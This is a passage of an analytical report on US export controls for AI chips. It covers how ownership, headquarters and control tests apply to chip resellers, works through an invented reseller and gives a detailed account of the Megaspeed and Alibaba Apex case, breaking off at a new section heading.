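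Suppose a local director owns all of a company's shares, but 90% of its money is a loan from a restricted group. Both 50% rules put the group's ownership at zero, because a lender is not an owner. The bank's form lists the director as both owner and manager. If the loan can be converted into shares, the result under the 50% rules could change on conversion, but not before.

The headquarters test is the only one of the four that might apply. The director is a person, so the reseller has no corporate parent on paper. BIS could argue that the reseller is headquartered in Shenzhen because all its important decisions are made there, or that the lender is its parent in substance, but neither argument is certain to succeed. The remote-access rule also directs data centres to check for direct or indirect "control", so the customer file should include the reseller's financing whether or not it triggers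 a licence requirement.

### The meaning of "headquartered"

The May 2026 guidance does not define "headquartered", and the word could refer to several places that are usually, but not always, the same.

A company's place of incorporation is the easiest indicator to check, but the headquarters test would miss many of the companies it was written for if it relied on that alone. Many large Chinese technology groups have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands. Alibaba's parent is registered there, but its managers run the group from Hangzhou.

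Asking where a company operates is also not enough, because a company can have a factory or an office in one country and its headquarters in another. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) includes a question about a company "located in China but headquartered in the U.S.", and BIS answered it on that basis.

The most natural meaning of "headquarters" is the place where a company is managed. This test works well for a group whose chief executive, board and finance department share a building, but its result is much less clear for a company whose chief executive lives in Singapore, whose board meets by video and whose 400 engineers work in Shenzhen.

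The headquarters test is hardest to apply to firms that relocate. Suppose a start-up founded in Beijing sets up a new parent company in Singapore, moves its three top managers there and leaves everyone else where they were. The move may be genuine, since founders relocate to be closer to customers and foreign investors, or it may be in name only. The guidance doesn't specify how many people have to move, or how long they have to stay, before the headquarters counts as having moved.

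A Chinese start-up that successfully moved its headquarters to California would no longer be a restricted-country company. Its Malaysian subsidiary could also use the exemption BIS gives American-owned companies from the five-country licence requirement.

A seller can reduce the uncertainty by asking where the ultimate parent's chief executive and finance chief work, where its board meets, and what address it gives investors. It can also ask which company includes the customer in its consolidated accounts. Accounting rules generally require a parent to consolidate the companies it controls, so an auditor may already have considered who controls the customer. If the answers point to different countries and one of them is restricted, the safest course is to ask BIS. In the 2023 FAQ, BIS suggested that a company unsure about the boundary between "development" and "production" could request an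 advisory opinion. A reseller could request one on the meaning of "headquartered", though the customer may not wait for the reply.

### Company registers

All these tests require information about owners, only some of which is in public registers. MassPoint's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended for One Year* warns that ownership information is often not public and that screening software will not reliably contain it. The US government's combined list of restricted parties includes an affiliate only if it has been listed in its own right.

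Singapore's register is among the more useful ones because anyone can buy an extract that names a company's direct shareholders. Singapore companies must also report any person or company that holds more than 25% of them or otherwise controls them, but only officials can see that information. Malaysia also collects details of beneficial owners but does not open them to the general public. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands, where many holding companies are registered, generally do not publish shareholders' names.

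A Singapore extract would probably be enough to apply the 50% rules to the reseller with owners of 30% and 25%, because it lists both owners. For the 60% of 60% chart, the extract would show the holding company. If that company is in the British Virgin Islands, ownership can't be traced further unless the customer provides more documents. For the reseller with borrowed money, the extract would name only the director, although a secured loan might appear in a separate public record of charges over the company's assets.

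Registers are less useful for the headquarters test. They list a registered office, which is often that of a law firm or a company secretarial provider, but not where the company makes its decisions. A seller applying this test will rely mainly on annual reports, the customer's own statements and whatever it can find out about the managers.

### The case for and against a fixed percentage

A fixed ownership threshold is easy to apply once the seller has a reliable ownership chart. A junior employee can add stakes of 30 and 25 percent, and a computer can do the same for thousands of customers. It is also predictable, which matters a great deal when liability is strict. Before signing a contract, a customer can work out whether it will need a licence, and a seller can show an inspector how it reached its decision.

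Fixed rules also protect honest customers. A company with a 10% Chinese shareholder and a Chinese-born director can point to the 50% rule and ask to be treated like any other customer. Under a general test of "influence", its treatment would depend on how cautious the seller's compliance staff were.

The objection to the 50% rules is that owners can avoid them by rearranging their shares. In the second chart, the smaller owner could sell six percentage points to an unlisted investor. The two owners' combined stake would fall from 55% to 49%, and both rules would stop applying even if the owners kept the same board seats and supply contracts. This change would not be expensive for a group that wants to rent $13 million worth of computing power a year. A group can also replace all its shares with loans, as in the third chart.

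Lowering the ownership threshold to 25% would not prevent avoidance, because owners would aim for stakes of 24%. It would also extend the rule to many more companies whose restricted shareholders have no say in the business.

The headquarters test is harder to avoid by selling a few shares than the ownership test, because it has no percentage threshold. But it is vague enough that two careful sellers can reach opposite conclusions about the same relocated start-up, which may then buy from the one that approved it. BIS could remove much of this uncertainty without adding a percentage threshold by publishing the factors it considers and a few worked examples.

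Until it does, it is sensible to treat the percentages as a minimum. A sale to a customer above the threshold needs a licence, and without one the seller should refuse it. A customer at 49%, or one that fell below 50% a month before it applied, passes the ownership test, but the seller should still find out who bought the shares, who paid for them and what rights the previous owner kept.

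## Assessing actual control and following the money

Actual control is the power to decide what a company does, whether that power comes from shares, contracts, money or people. Someone who holds no shares in a company, such as its main lender, can control it even if the company passes every ownership test. Much of the evidence of control is in private documents.

US export rules direct sellers to look for control but include little guidance on recognising it. Officials in investment review, defence contracting and sanctions have defined it for much longer. Their definitions do not determine whether a chip sale needs a licence, but they are a good guide to what a seller should look for.

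### Four legal definitions of control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control* defines control for these reviews as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to decide important matters affecting a company. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or "other means". These matters include pledging the company's main assets, approving its budget, entering or ending significant contracts, and appointing senior managers or staff with access to sensitive technology. This definition would cover an outsider whose consent a chip reseller needed before it could mortgage its servers or sign a large customer.

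American defence contractors that handle classified information face a broader test, called "foreign ownership, control or influence". The Defense Security Service's archived page *Foreign Ownership Control or Influence (FOCI)* describes this as a foreign interest's power over a company's management or operations, "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable". The power matters only if it could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or, as Corporate Compliance Insights adds, harm the company's work on classified contracts.

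Contractors must complete a form about their foreign ties. According to National Law Review's *Foreign Buyers Do Make a Difference*, it covers foreign citizens in senior posts, foreign power over board appointments, debts to foreign persons, and any foreign person who supplies 5% or more of the company's revenue. A reseller that completed it honestly would have to disclose a dominant foreign lender or customer, even one that owned no shares.

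Officials then judge how serious the foreign influence is. They consider factors such as the foreign party's record of espionage and unauthorised technology transfer, according to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Factors*. *FOCI and the SF-328* notes that many approved contractors have foreign shareholders, because officials can accept a risk if the company takes steps to reduce it.

The EU added a definition of "controlling" a company to its main Russia asset-freeze regulation in October 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2037* (2025) lists eight criteria and allows for others. The eight include the right to appoint most of the board, dominant influence in practice without a formal right to it, the right to use "all or part of the assets" of a company, and guaranteeing its debts. The Council's *EU Best Practices for the effective implementation of restrictive measures*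 (2024) lists the same criteria and treats meeting any one of them as control unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Cloud companies need that last qualification because, under a literal reading of the criterion about using assets, every customer that rents a server would control the company that owns it.

British sanctions law covers control that nobody has yet used. A sanctioned person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, have its affairs run as they wished "in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means". The UK government's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a founder who transfers all his shares to three associates, resigns as a director and takes no further part in the business. An old deed lets him replace most of the board by written notice, so he probably still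 has control.

LexBlog's *UK Government Seeks Evidence on Ownership and Control in Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) notes that the EU puts more weight than the UK on evidence of current control, and that most US sanctions programmes have no control test. The British test would therefore be the most useful for identifying control by a restricted group that has not interfered with a reseller's managers but could replace them at any time.

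### How control works without shares

The simplest way to control a company without owning it is to direct the people who run it. A nominee director holds the post but takes instructions from someone else. This is often innocent, because Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, and foreign owners commonly hire one from a service firm. The arrangement becomes a concern when nobody else on the board seems to make decisions either.

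Shared officers are easier to find. If a reseller's finance chief also works in a restricted group's treasury department, the group knows what the reseller can afford and may be deciding what it buys. The EU guidance also warns about advisers who make the final decisions despite a modest title, and about new owners who used to work for the previous owner and paid an abnormally low price.

Trusts can similarly hide a controller. Strahberger (2026), in *Application of EU sanctions law to trust structures*, describes rulings that apply EU asset freezes based on who still has practical influence over a trust's assets or can still realistically benefit from them, regardless of who holds legal title.

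A director's nationality is weak evidence of who controls a company. The EU's Court of Justice held that having two Russians on the board of an Italian catering company did not, on the basis of their nationality alone, show that the company was acting at Russian direction, according to Houthoff's *CJEU clarifies concept ‘on behalf or at the direction of’* (2026). The court reasoned that the company's money goes to its shareholders, and that directors who diverted it would risk personal liability. This reasoning is less reassuring for a company that sells computing power, because a director can give a former colleague a login without any money leaving the company.

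Rights to veto decisions or appoint managers can matter more than a large shareholding. In one of the CFIUS examples, an investor with 7% of the votes controls a company because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. In another, an investor has control with 9% and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections, such as a veto on selling all the company's assets. A lender with no shares can obtain the same vetoes through a loan agreement. At a chip reseller, the vetoes that best indicate control are those over the budget, new customers and the choice of chief executive.

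The terms of a loan matter as much as its size. A borrower with a five-year loan and fixed repayments is largely free to run its business as long as it pays on time. If the lender can demand full repayment at any time, the borrower has to consider the lender's wishes constantly.

A guarantee is a promise to repay a company's debt if the company cannot. It is easy to miss because the money comes from an ordinary bank, which might have refused to lend without the guarantee. A guarantor that repays the whole debt can usually take over the bank's claims on the company, including any security.

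Customers that pay in advance are also financing the company, but money they have already paid gives them little power over it. If the company fails, they may have to wait with its other creditors for whatever is left. A customer has more influence while it still has instalments to pay, especially if it decides whether the company has met the conditions for the next one.

Security over assets lets a creditor seize them after a default. A creditor with security over the whole business can often appoint someone to run it, and one with security over the shares can become the owner. Before a default, the creditor may have no say in the business. The definition of default therefore deserves careful reading. A missed payment usually counts, but some agreements also let the lender declare a default after any change it considers harmful.

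A dominant customer has influence because it can threaten to leave. That threat is stronger if the customer can leave at a month's notice than if it must pay for three years whether or not it uses the chips. A reseller may also depend on a customer's engineers, software or billing system. *New US export controls increase risks and diligence requirements for international exporters* (Cook, 2026) lists such "operational interdependence" among the red flags that accompanied the suspended Affiliates Rule.

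Administrator access is a form of control specific to computing. Administrators can create accounts, assign machines and sometimes delete the records of both. If a restricted group's engineers have this access, the group can use idle chips without a contract or an invoice, and the reseller's board may never find out. Many companies have legitimate reasons to outsource administration, so a seller should ask whether the reseller's own staff can monitor the outside administrators and revoke their access.

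### How much evidence is enough

A seller that looks for influence will find some at almost every company. Two other recent EU rulings help a seller decide how much influence is too much.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) concerned EM System, a Lithuanian company. Two banks had frozen its assets because a sanctioned Belarusian held half its shares. The court allowed authorities to presume control from a stake of that size, but said the company must have a chance to disprove it.

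In September 2026 the court considered the case of Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity importer that Lithuania had put on a national asset-freeze list. Lithuania reasoned that President Putin controlled the company because its Russian parent's main shareholders were indirectly state-owned. The court held that a "link" with a sanctioned person was not enough and that authorities needed "objective and sufficiently solid" evidence, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice judgment on national lists of entities* (2026). Russia's political system was relevant background but could not replace that evidence. The UK government's *Ownership and Control* similarly rejects any presumption that Putin controls every company in Russia.

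By the same reasoning, a seller should not conclude that a restricted group runs a Singapore reseller because the founder was born in China or the largest customer is based in Beijing. However, turning down a contract does much less harm than a government freezing a company's assets, and the seller may break export law if it proceeds despite a high probability of a prohibited use. The seller will therefore sometimes have to refuse on evidence that would not satisfy a court. A reasonable practice is to treat such links as grounds for asking questions, show the customer what looks wrong, and refuse if the answers are missing or conflict with the documents.

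### An order of work

In its *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, OFSI, lists possible areas of enquiry, including how buyers paid for their shares, how directors got their jobs, who guaranteed the company's loans and who benefits from its transactions. OFSI does not prescribe a method. A supplier could examine a reseller in the order below, starting with the owners and ending with whether the company could afford what it bought.

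| Subject | Question | Documents | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Who holds the shares, and who has a right to acquire them? | Company register extracts, shareholder agreements, share options | Unwritten promises |
| People | Who chooses the managers, and who instructs them? | Board minutes, employment contracts, the list of people who can sign for the bank account | Instructions by telephone |
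| Funding | Who supplied or guaranteed the money? | Audited accounts, loan agreements, bank confirmations | Personal loans to the owner |
| Rights on default | Who can take the machines or the company? | Charge register, security documents, guarantees | Leased machines that already belong to someone else |
| Users | Who uses the chips, and who can assign them? | Customer contracts, usage logs, the list of administrator accounts | The person behind an authorised account |
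| Fit | Could this company pay for these purchases? | Purchase orders, bank statements, cash-flow forecast | Purchases through another company |

A charge register is a public list of assets that companies have pledged to creditors. A bank confirmation is a letter in which a bank states a customer's balances, loans and security. The bank should send it directly to the supplier or an auditor so the customer cannot alter it.

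ThinkSet's *AI Infrastructure* (2025) warns against relying on customers' certificates about how they will use a product. Contracts and accounts can also mislead, so it helps to compare documents from different sources. For example, a loan agreement may name a lender in Singapore when the bank statement shows that the money came from Shenzhen, or a customer contract may be for 300 chips when the usage logs show 500.

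The supplier should write down how it reached its conclusion. Kharon recommends keeping records that show how a seller identified each computing customer's ultimate parent. Good records can reduce a penalty in Britain, where OFSI treats an honest mistake about control more leniently if the company can prove that it did appropriate research and reached a reasonable conclusion. OFSI also expects companies to repeat their checks during a continuing relationship.

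This much work makes sense only for customers in the enhanced tier, and even there a supplier can stop early if the owners, managers and lenders are all well known and independent of one another.

### An invented reseller

Suppose a Singapore company called Meranti owns 4,000 H100s in a data centre in Japan. It paid $150 million for the chips, servers and networking. Its founder, a Singaporean, holds all the shares, and none of its managers works for anyone else. Before selling Meranti more chips, a server supplier wants to know whether a particular Chinese group controls the company.

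The accounts and loan agreements show where the $150 million came from:

- $6 million from the founder
- $54 million from a Singapore bank, with a guarantee from the Chinese group
- $30 million from the group's finance company in Hong Kong
- $60 million from the group's Singapore subsidiary, as a prepayment for computing power.

The group paid $90 million of its own money, or 60% of the purchase. It also guaranteed a loan, so 96% of the purchase depended on its support. If the group had also lent the founder her $6 million, that share would be 100%.

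The group's subsidiary rents 2,800 of the 4,000 chips, or 70%. The usage logs show that a broker renting another 600 chips connects through the subsidiary's administrator accounts. If the broker is acting for the group, the group's share of capacity is 85%. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a contract to provide the broker with technical support, so the supplier has to ask.

The subsidiary pays $1.75 an hour for each chip because it prepaid, while everyone else pays $2. If customers rent all the chips for a full year, Meranti earns about $63.9 million, including $42.9 million (67%) from the subsidiary. Including the broker raises the group's share to 84%.

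| Measure | Group's share | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 0% | The group is not a registered owner | Whether it has other ways to give orders |
| Funding | 60%, or 96% with the guarantee | Meranti could not have bought the chips without the group | Whether the group can direct the business |
| Revenue | 67%, or 84% with the broker | Losing the group would probably ruin Meranti | Whether the group is free to leave |
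| Capacity | 70%, or 85% with the broker | Who gets most of the computing power | Who decides how Meranti uses the rest |

The capacity figure matters most for the November 2026 remote-access rule. The subsidiary's 2,800 chips make up more than half of the site and have an aggregate TPP of about 44 million, nearly four times the threshold. The supplier would need a licence to send more chips there even if the group had no influence over Meranti's management.

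If the group controls Meranti, BIS could argue that Meranti is a restricted-country company. On that reading, advanced chips sent to any Meranti site outside the United States would need a licence, no matter who used them.

Judging by its accounts, Meranti appears to be a healthy company. If it spends $14 million a year on electricity, space and staff, pays 8% interest on its two loans, and writes off the cost of the chips over four years, it would report a pre-tax profit of about $5.7 million.

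Meranti's bank statements would show only $21 million in cash coming in, all from the broker and the other customers, because the subsidiary has already paid for its first year. Running costs and $6.7 million in interest use up nearly all of that. If Meranti also has to repay a quarter of the bank loan, or $13.5 million, it will be about $13.2 million short.

The founder probably can't cover the shortfall. Unless another lender helps, Meranti will have to ask the group for more money or miss the payment, in which case the bank will turn to the group as guarantor. The group will probably be setting terms within a year, even if it has never interfered before.

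### A large customer or a controller

Many data-centre companies would say this financing is normal. Chips are expensive, banks want security, and customers pay in advance to make sure someone builds the capacity they need. CoreWeave, a large American AI cloud company, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and has borrowed billions of dollars against its chips and contracts, but that does not mean Microsoft controls it. Similarly, CFIUS does not normally review a foreign loan to an American business, even a secured one, unless a default might soon give the lender control.

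None of these facts proves control on its own. A rule that treated providing 60% of a company's funding as control would wrongly catch many ordinary companies. The supplier has to find out what the group can make Meranti do, which depends on the contracts.

Suppose the prepayment buys a fixed number of chip-hours, and the balance falls as the subsidiary uses them. The group's loan runs for four years at a market rate, and its only veto lets it stop Meranti from pledging the same machines to two creditors. Meranti's own staff run the machines. The founder can borrow elsewhere, refuse to expand, and rent the other 1,200 chips to anyone. In that case, the group is a very large customer and a lender. Its guarantee would still meet one of the EU criteria, but Meranti could use these contracts to argue that the group is not in control.

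Suppose the shares of funding, revenue and capacity are the same, but Meranti needs the group's consent for its budget, every large new customer and any change of chief executive. The group's engineers hold the only administrator accounts. If Meranti misses a payment, the group can buy the company for $1.

The group now has control under the CFIUS definition because it can decide several of the listed matters. It probably has control under the British test too, since it can already get its way in significant respects. EU guidance treats a sanctioned former owner's option to buy back a company on easy terms as a reason to investigate further, and the group's $1 option should prompt the same concern. Given the $13.2 million shortfall, the group may well be able to exercise the option within a year.

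Some combinations of facts are particularly strong signs of control:

- The same group is the main lender, guarantor and customer, so the company has nobody to turn to after a disagreement.
- A customer has paid for far more computing power than it could use, or its prepaid balance never falls.
- A creditor has both a claim on the chips and administrator access, so it can take over the machines without going to court.
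- A customer can veto rentals to anyone else, including rentals of chips it is not paying for.

Evidence that the group does not control the company includes a loan from an independent bank without a guarantee, other customers waiting for capacity, and past refusals of the group's requests. Board minutes or emails about a rejected price cut may be more convincing than written assurances of independence.

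The supplier may also be able to reduce the group's control instead of refusing the sale, as American officials do with defence contractors. It could require Meranti to take back the administrator accounts and end the group's vetoes over customers and the chief executive before any new chips arrive. After a month, it could check the logs to see whether the group's engineers had gone. The subsidiary's 2,800 chips would still need a licence.

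### What only a government can find out

Apart from public registers, nearly all the documents in this investigation come from Meranti or from someone who needs its permission to release them. The supplier can't make a Hong Kong bank reveal who paid the founder, search an office for a secret agreement, or read the chief executive's messages. It can't see Singapore's official records of who controls each company. It also can't tell whether the same group is financing six other resellers.

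Even an honest customer may not have the answers. For example, a founder may know that a trust lent her money but not who funds or controls the trust.

OFSI received 42 responses when it asked for evidence about the British control test in 2026. In *Ownership and control*, it reports that judging control also costs companies more when they have little information, because they do more research, hire lawyers and refer decisions to senior managers.

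Governments can do more than resellers to trace assets and assess who controls a company. OFSI can demand information about sanctioned people's assets, and refusing to provide it is an offence. EU countries must share relevant information with one another to help assess control.

Governments can also publish what they find. Lithuania, France and Latvia maintain lists of companies that they believe sanctioned people own or control. In the Inter Rao case, the Court of Justice accepted such lists even if some companies can challenge their inclusion only afterwards, as long as the authorities give reasons as soon as possible. BIS could publish a similar list of companies that it considers to have their headquarters in a restricted country, including those that have moved only on paper. This would save sellers from each repeating the same search with weaker powers. A company that BIS listed by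 mistake would know whom to challenge, whereas a customer that a private seller turns away may never learn why.

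## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, resembles the invented Meranti in several ways. Alibaba paid it large sums in advance, rented much of its capacity and took security over one of its subsidiaries, but did not appear among its shareholders. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies this, and no court or government agency has published a finding that it did.

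### From games company to Nvidia partner

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, owned by a Chinese games group. It changed its name in March 2023, according to company filings reported in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). By then it belonged to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman.

Mozur and Satariano report in *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions* that Nvidia's sales team introduced her to Alibaba in 2022. In 2023, she and her husband pitched investors in Shanghai on an AI business in Southeast Asia and hinted that a rich customer would pay for the chips.

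Megaspeed changed owners again that autumn. Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, appointed a Singapore citizen as a director on 31 October, and he joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later. On 10 November, Alice Huang's company in the British Virgin Islands sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, according to the timeline in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner on 14 November. On 17 November, the United States began requiring licences for chip sales to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

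The timing of the sale may be a coincidence, but Alice Huang remained involved in the company afterwards. According to media reports, she stepped down as managing director that month, yet US officials say she was chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's government describes her as one of the company's former "key controllers", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role.

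### Alibaba's money

Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary it set up in Singapore in July 2023. Apex was easy to identify as an Alibaba company, since its registered office is in a building that Alibaba leases. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, in The Straits Times, traces Apex's ownership through one Cayman Islands company to Alibaba's listed parent.

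Apex and Megaspeed signed a service agreement dated 8 January 2024. On 18 June, Apex prepaid up to nearly $474 million, according to Singapore records described in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*. Chips began arriving at about the same time. Indonesian customs recorded 60 servers with H200 chips on 12 June, and 30 servers with H800 chips entered Malaysia on 21 June. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit and said companies like Megaspeed usually wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy.

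Reports differ on what Apex received as security. Hindustan Times mentions shares in Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The Straits Times lists equipment and intellectual property. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a Financial Times report that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. All three could be parts of one package, but only a pledge of shares could make Apex the owner of Speedmatrix after a default.

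Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, its revenue from zero to $294 million, and its after-tax loss from $21,283 to $20 million. Apex's June prepayment was at most 16% of the 2024 assets, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere, and Megaspeed has not disclosed where. Its cash-flow statement shows only $844,555 going to investing activities in 2024, far too little to explain the growth in assets. Perhaps customers or lenders paid suppliers directly, or the statement covers less of the group than the balance sheet does. Anyone supplying Megaspeed on credit should have wanted an explanation.

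More of Alibaba's money followed through Apex. An unnamed source quoted by CNA said that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises internal Megaspeed records that include two refundable deposits from Apex in March 2025, of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. With the 2024 prepayment, they total about $4.1 billion, close to the unnamed source's figure, though no report confirms that it is the same money.

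The records Reuters obtained cover 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion. That total counts some deals more than once, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. One agreement was for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule. If it refers to 4-bit numbers, it is 15 times the threshold.

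Washington allowed such rentals for years, as Hindustan Times notes, before BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule.

### The inquiry and the "no sell" decision

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing what it called suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singapore officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

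Nvidia's chief executive told senators that the company's general counsel had made the "no sell" decision after someone blocked inspections of some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Trade records nevertheless show that Speedmatrix kept buying hardware for months after Nvidia's decision. Financial Express, citing the New York Times, reports that the company bought more than $4.8 billion worth between June 2024 and February 2026, eight months after the decision.

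The most likely explanation is that Megaspeed bought mainly from server makers and not from Nvidia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported in October 2025 that most of Megaspeed's first $2 billion or so of chips had come from the US branch of a sanctioned Chinese company. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* identifies the supplier's parent as Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, and says the American unit was not listed and took the name Aivres. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it refuses a sale by a server maker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), "if one of our OEM customers identifies the company for any planned shipment". Nvidia can therefore block a sale only if the server maker tells it who the buyer is, and it can't recall chips that a server maker already has in stock.

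It is also unclear how much hardware arrived after June 2025. Sales surged in the six weeks before 15 May, when worldwide licence requirements were due to begin, so a large part of the $4.8 billion may predate Nvidia's decision. The published totals are hard to reconcile. HeadTopics gives about $2 billion for Megaspeed's imports in the second half of 2024, and NDTV gives $4.6 billion for Speedmatrix's imports from one server maker between December 2024 and December 2025. These add up to well over $4.8 billion unless most of the 2024 imports arrived in December and were counted in both figures. Monthly figures from customs or the server makers would show how much arrived after June.

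Later deliveries would not show that Nvidia broke its own rule or that the server makers broke the law. "No sell" was a private decision, and Megaspeed was not yet on the Entity List. But for such a decision to work, a supplier has to give its server makers the name of every related company and check where the servers go.

### The November 2026 listing

On 23 November 2026, BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, three other affiliates and Apex. BIS reviews applications for licences to supply them under a presumption of denial.

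BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. BIS did not say that diversion had occurred. The notice also describes the companies as acting contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. That description sounds more like a finding, but it does not identify any shipment. Bloomberg's reporters could not establish what had led BIS to list Apex.

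Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. It plans to challenge the decision. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illegal transfers. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. During that time, a seller that searched only the Entity List would have found nothing against Megaspeed. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025. Nvidia has said its policy is to strictly follow official lists and end-user prohibitions, but its "no sell" decision went further than the Entity List required.

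### Evidence of diversion

Several reports since the summer, of varying strength, suggest that restricted chips reached China through people or companies connected with Megaspeed. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of Megaspeed's chips had gone on to China. Indonesian police reportedly raided a local Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found server racks without their processors, which is a serious warning sign but doesn't show where the processors went.

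The best-documented chips are in China, but nobody has publicly connected them to Megaspeed's purchases. Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips to three Chinese companies with ties to Alice Huang or her family (*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). The reporters matched serial numbers in Chinese filings with manufacturers' records, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. The matching records are strong evidence that the servers exist and of who bought them, but they don't show that the servers passed through Megaspeed, and the supply route remains unclear. The internal records Reuters reviewed don't show any hardware reaching China either.

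Nvidia's position has shifted. Its chief executive said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he told House members that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later he told senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating whether that company or its affiliates were involved.

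The Justice Department is still conducting a criminal investigation and had not charged Megaspeed by late November, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Singapore, which enforces its own laws rather than American export controls, is still investigating Megaspeed and six people. Police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Singapore also says it has received only "limited" help from the United States. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary if he does not appear on 17 December.

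### Who could see what at the time

Reporters have published most of these facts since October 2025, so the facts look more obvious now than they were at the time. The table shows who could have known each fact when it was new.

| Fact | Date | Who could see it then |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed came from a Chinese games group | March 2023 | Anyone who bought its register file |
| Alibaba was its likely main customer | 2022–2023 | Nvidia; investors heard only a hint |
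| Swiftdata, a company a few weeks old, bought it | November 2023 | Anyone who bought both companies' register files |
| Apex agreed to buy its services | January 2024 | Megaspeed and Alibaba |
| Apex prepaid up to $474 million and took security | June 2024 | Both companies; probably anyone who later searched the charge registers |
| Speedmatrix and others imported chips on a large scale | From June 2024 | Customs officials, server makers and subscribers to trade data |
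| The Commerce Department was investigating | 2024 | The department; Nvidia's chief executive from some time that year; the public from October 2025 |
| A presentation showed a Shanghai project as its largest facility | 2024 | Investors who received it |
| Assets reached $3 billion | End of 2024 | Megaspeed and its auditor; the public only after it filed its accounts |
| Apex's new deposits came to $3.64 billion | March 2025 | Megaspeed and Apex |
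| Someone blocked inspections of some shipments | By June 2025 | Nvidia |
| Nvidia stopped selling | June 2025 | Nvidia, and any server maker whose order it refused |
| Racks in Indonesia were missing their processors | 2026 | Indonesian police |
| BIS listed seven companies | 23 November 2026 | Everyone |

### November 2023

Megaspeed closely matched two of Nvidia's ownership criteria, neither of which covered who ran the company. NDTV reports that server makers had to show that a buyer had three years of corporate records and was not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. Megaspeed had existed since 2015, although under another name and in another business, and its owner had been Singaporean since 10 November.

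Nvidia's chief executive testified that its vetting had covered Megaspeed's engineering ability, its access to land and power, and commitments from customers such as Alibaba. These are sensible checks on whether a partner can pay its bills and build a data centre, but they would not show whether the previous owner was still in charge.

A check on who controlled Megaspeed would have raised concerns that month. The register files showed a recent Chinese owner, a change of business and, four days before the partnership, a sale to a company only a few weeks old. Megaspeed had no revenue. A careful supplier would have asked who paid for the shares, whether Alice Huang kept any right to buy them back, and who would manage the company after the sale.

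Those facts would not have justified a refusal. Many honest AI cloud companies looked much the same in late 2023. Renting computing power to Alibaba was generally considered legal, and Nvidia had brought Megaspeed and Alibaba together. The reasonable response would have been to put Megaspeed in the enhanced tier and inspect its sites once the chips arrived.

### The end of 2024

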